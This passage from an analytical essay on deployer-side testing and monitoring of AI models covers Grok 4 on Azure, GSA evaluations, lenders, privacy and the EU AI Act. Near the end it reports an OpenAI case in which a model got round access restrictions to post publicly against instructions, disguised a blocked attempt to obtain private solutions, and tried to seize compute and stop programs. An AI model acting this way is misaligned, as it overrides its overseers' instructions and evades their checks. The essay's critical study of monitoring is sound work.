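Microsoft also had to decide whether to adopt a language model it hadn't built, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Unlike an ordinary deployer, Microsoft hosts other companies' models on its cloud service, Azure. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, days after its chatbot had praised Hitler on X. Microsoft's staff spent that month testing the model for weaknesses, and a source called some of the first reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of offering the model to every customer.

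Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to everyone, Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. But in its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warns that it found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered, with a higher risk of harmful content, and advises customers to run their own evaluations first. In *grok-4-20-reasoning*, which covers a later version, Microsoft requires customers to use two safeguards and admits that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

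The tests therefore didn't stop the launch, but they seem to have slowed it and changed the conditions of sale. Microsoft makes money when customers use the models it hosts, so its criticism of one is more credible than its praise would be. It also put the warning where a lender would see it before choosing the model. The lender would still have to find out for itself how Grok handles loans.

#### Testing without the power to decide

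The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, also tests models before adopting them. In 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had developed its own method for testing how well models resist attacks and whether they spread hate speech. He said in another FedScoop interview that the agency approves model families that pass.

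The General Services Administration (GSA) kept Grok off USAi, a platform where federal employees experiment with different models, largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). But the Pentagon approved Grok for classified work. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* criticizes the administration for going ahead after GSA officials had warned that the model was too compliant and easy to manipulate. Public Citizen campaigns against the government's use of Grok, and the Pentagon may have had reasons that its critics leave out. The fourth premise nevertheless assumes that the people who see the test results can influence the decision, and in a large organisation they often can't.

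### Expertise, duplication and privacy

Most deployers have no AI researchers and can't look inside the model, but the Michigan team needed only the sepsis scores and the hospital's own records. Looking inside a model helps explain a fault, but a lender can decide whether to keep using its assistant for hardship cases once it knows how often the assistant fails.

Lack of expertise is a bigger problem. A university hospital has doctors who can define sepsis and statisticians who can measure an AUC, but most lenders have no equivalent staff. Even organisations with many doctors skip validation. Wong and colleagues noted in 2026 that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without it. A bad test can also be worse than none. A lender that tests a model with 100 easy questions and sees no failures might cut the staff who would have caught real failures. A deployer without a statistician would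 do better to have someone who knows the customers read 50 conversations a week and write down what went wrong, which avoids false confidence even though it can't measure rare failures.

Separate testing wastes money too. If 100 lenders each spend £30,000 on tests, they spend £3 million between them, much of it on the same questions about late fees. Some repetition is useful, given how much the sepsis results varied between hospitals, but lenders might get it more cheaply by following the method of the 2026 sepsis study. Each site ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers compared the results without moving patient data between sites. Lenders could share questions and scoring rules, and each could run them on its own assistant.

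Someone has to organise and pay for the shared part. Trout and colleagues recall that insurers did this for electricity, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards. A trade association could do it for lenders, though it might be reluctant to set a test that its own members would fail. Each lender should also keep some test cases private, in case the shared ones leak into a model's training data.

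#### Watching people as well as the model

Monitoring a model usually means reading what people typed. A customer who explains why she can't pay may mention an illness or a divorce. When employees use an assistant at work, its logs also show who works slowly, who asks basic questions and who complains about the boss. An employer could start keeping these logs for safety and end up using them in performance reviews.

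This is a real drawback, and it is missing from the table above. The lender can reduce it by testing mostly with invented records, removing names before staff read conversations, deleting the logs on a fixed date and forbidding managers to use them in appraisals. But it can't remove everything personal and still check for unequal treatment, because it needs some idea of which customers belong to which group. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

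#### The manager who chose the model

The manager who chose the lender's model, like the housing association's director, may prefer not to know about its faults. So the conclusion can be true of the company even if it isn't true of anyone with the power to order a test.

American bank regulators have a sensible answer to this, which they call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as a review by objective experts with enough skill, independence and standing to get the model changed. A small lender could approximate this by giving the job to whoever handles complaints and having that person report directly to the board.

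### When the findings stay private

Even a deployer that tests well may help nobody else. Testing is a public-good problem, as in the earlier liability example: a test may be worth more to 100 deployers together than it costs, but not enough to any one of them to pay for it alone. A lender that runs the test anyway and finds a fault has as little reason to announce it as the housing association did.

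The easiest remedy is to tell the provider, which can check whether the fault affects other customers and repair it for all of them. A useful report includes the snapshot, the settings, some prompts with invented customer details, and the numbers of tests and failures. But the provider might fix the fault without telling its customers, and other lenders would then never learn that they had given bad advice for six months. So the lender should also ask whether the provider will tell its other customers.

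Trout and colleagues want insurers to fill part of this gap with a shared incident database that combines public reports with private information from policyholders. They model it on CyberAcuView, which does a similar job for cyber insurance. They argue that any advantage an insurer gains by keeping its data private will fade quickly because AI changes so fast. That pace also limits the database's value, since incidents involving older models may reveal little about newer ones.

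A deployer can also ask for better contract terms. The most useful would probably be advance notice of changes to the model, its filters and the rules for routing requests, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. The contract could also set a deadline for answering fault reports and allow the deployer to publish its test results. A large bank might get some of these terms, while a small lender will usually have to accept the standard ones unless it buys through a larger group. Advance notice is much more useful to a deployer that has tests ready to run.

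### What the law requires

Article 26 of the EU AI Act would legally require some of what the argument recommends. A company that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company finds a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, which addresses the secrecy of private findings. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them, which addresses some of the worry about watching staff.

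None of this applies yet. Orrick reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the main group of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 26 is in section 3. Before the amendments' final adoption, Secure Privacy pointed out that they would delay deployers' duties without changing them.

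The duties also won't cover most of the deployers in these examples. A model that judges whether someone can repay a loan counts as high-risk, but an assistant that explains late fees probably doesn't, and neither does the housing association's help page. Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have.

The American guidance for banks has a different gap. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that comes close to the deployer's argument. The agencies recognise that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still consider it sound practice to validate the supplier's model and check its results against real outcomes.

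But they left out generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management is supposed to cover those. So an American bank has detailed advice on checking a credit score it buys from a supplier, but that advice doesn't cover the chatbot that explains the score to customers. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can act against unsafe practices.

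In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, the regulators promised to request information about banks' use of generative AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A contributor to American Banker complained that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many of the difficult questions themselves.

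### Does the argument work for providers?

Much of the argument is stronger when the provider does the monitoring. Where its privacy promises allow, a provider can look at traffic from all its customers, and it can retrain a faulty model instead of working around it. It is also the only company that can monitor a model before release.

The second premise has a close parallel here, since a provider's tests before use may not cover what happens in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), for example, describes a general-purpose model the company had built that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and it soon misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed.

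In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The results were for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the rules asked contestants to submit entries publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and posted its entry. Earlier models had given up at those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

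In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. After an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI responded in several stages:

1. It paused internal access to the model.
2. It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
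3. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.
4. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the work and alert the user.
5. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place.
6. It restored limited access and kept watching.

This is good evidence that monitoring can find faults that tests miss, because OpenAI had strong reasons to catch them beforehand and didn't. It is much weaker evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but doesn't give the number of replays, the share caught or the rate of false alarms. It also took the replayed situations from failures it already knew about, and a monitor that recognises those could still miss a new kind.

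OpenAI rated every failure the monitor missed in the replays as low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. An outside assessor might have given more weight to what would have happened if these attempts had succeeded.

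The post also says that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The post appeared on the day OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement could still be accurate, because it was about internal use of the long-running model and the attack came from security tests. But a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had its agents under control. A provider's assurance about one monitored activity is very weak evidence about activities it monitors less closely.

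The third premise helps explain which faults a provider will watch for. An agent that breaks out of its restrictions threatens the provider's own computers and secrets, so OpenAI had a strong interest in stopping it. A dialect gap mostly harms tenants the provider will never meet. Pausing internal research also costs less than withdrawing a product that people pay for. OpenAI did withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only after users complained.

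Only the provider can do this kind of monitoring, and it also judges the results. It decides which failures are serious, when to end a pause and how much to publish. Embedded evaluators can check some of those decisions, and a provider could make that easier by writing down in advance what result would justify restoring access. OpenAI's account includes no such threshold, so a reader can't tell how bad the replays would have had to be for the model to stay switched off. A provider could also let someone whose work doesn't depend on the model decide whether to restore access, and publish the numbers of sessions, alerts and confirmed failures.
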